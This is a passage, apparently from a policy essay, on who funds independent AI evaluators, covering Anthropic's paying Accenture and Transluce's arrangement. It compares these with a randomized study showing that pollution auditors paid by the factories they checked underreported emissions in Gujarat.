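Advance acceptance is a more demanding test, because the public bears much of the risk and has agreed to nothing. People who didn't know whether a model was safe would have little reason to let its developer pick and pay the assessor. Anthropic partly concedes this in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly, although it considers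 pooled or government funding better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. These ties fit poorly with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators not depend financially on the company they assess. Transluce avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and faced spot checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how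 much the random assignment contributed. Testing for pollution is also far more standardized than testing an AI model, and few organizations could join a pool of qualified AI assessors. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.
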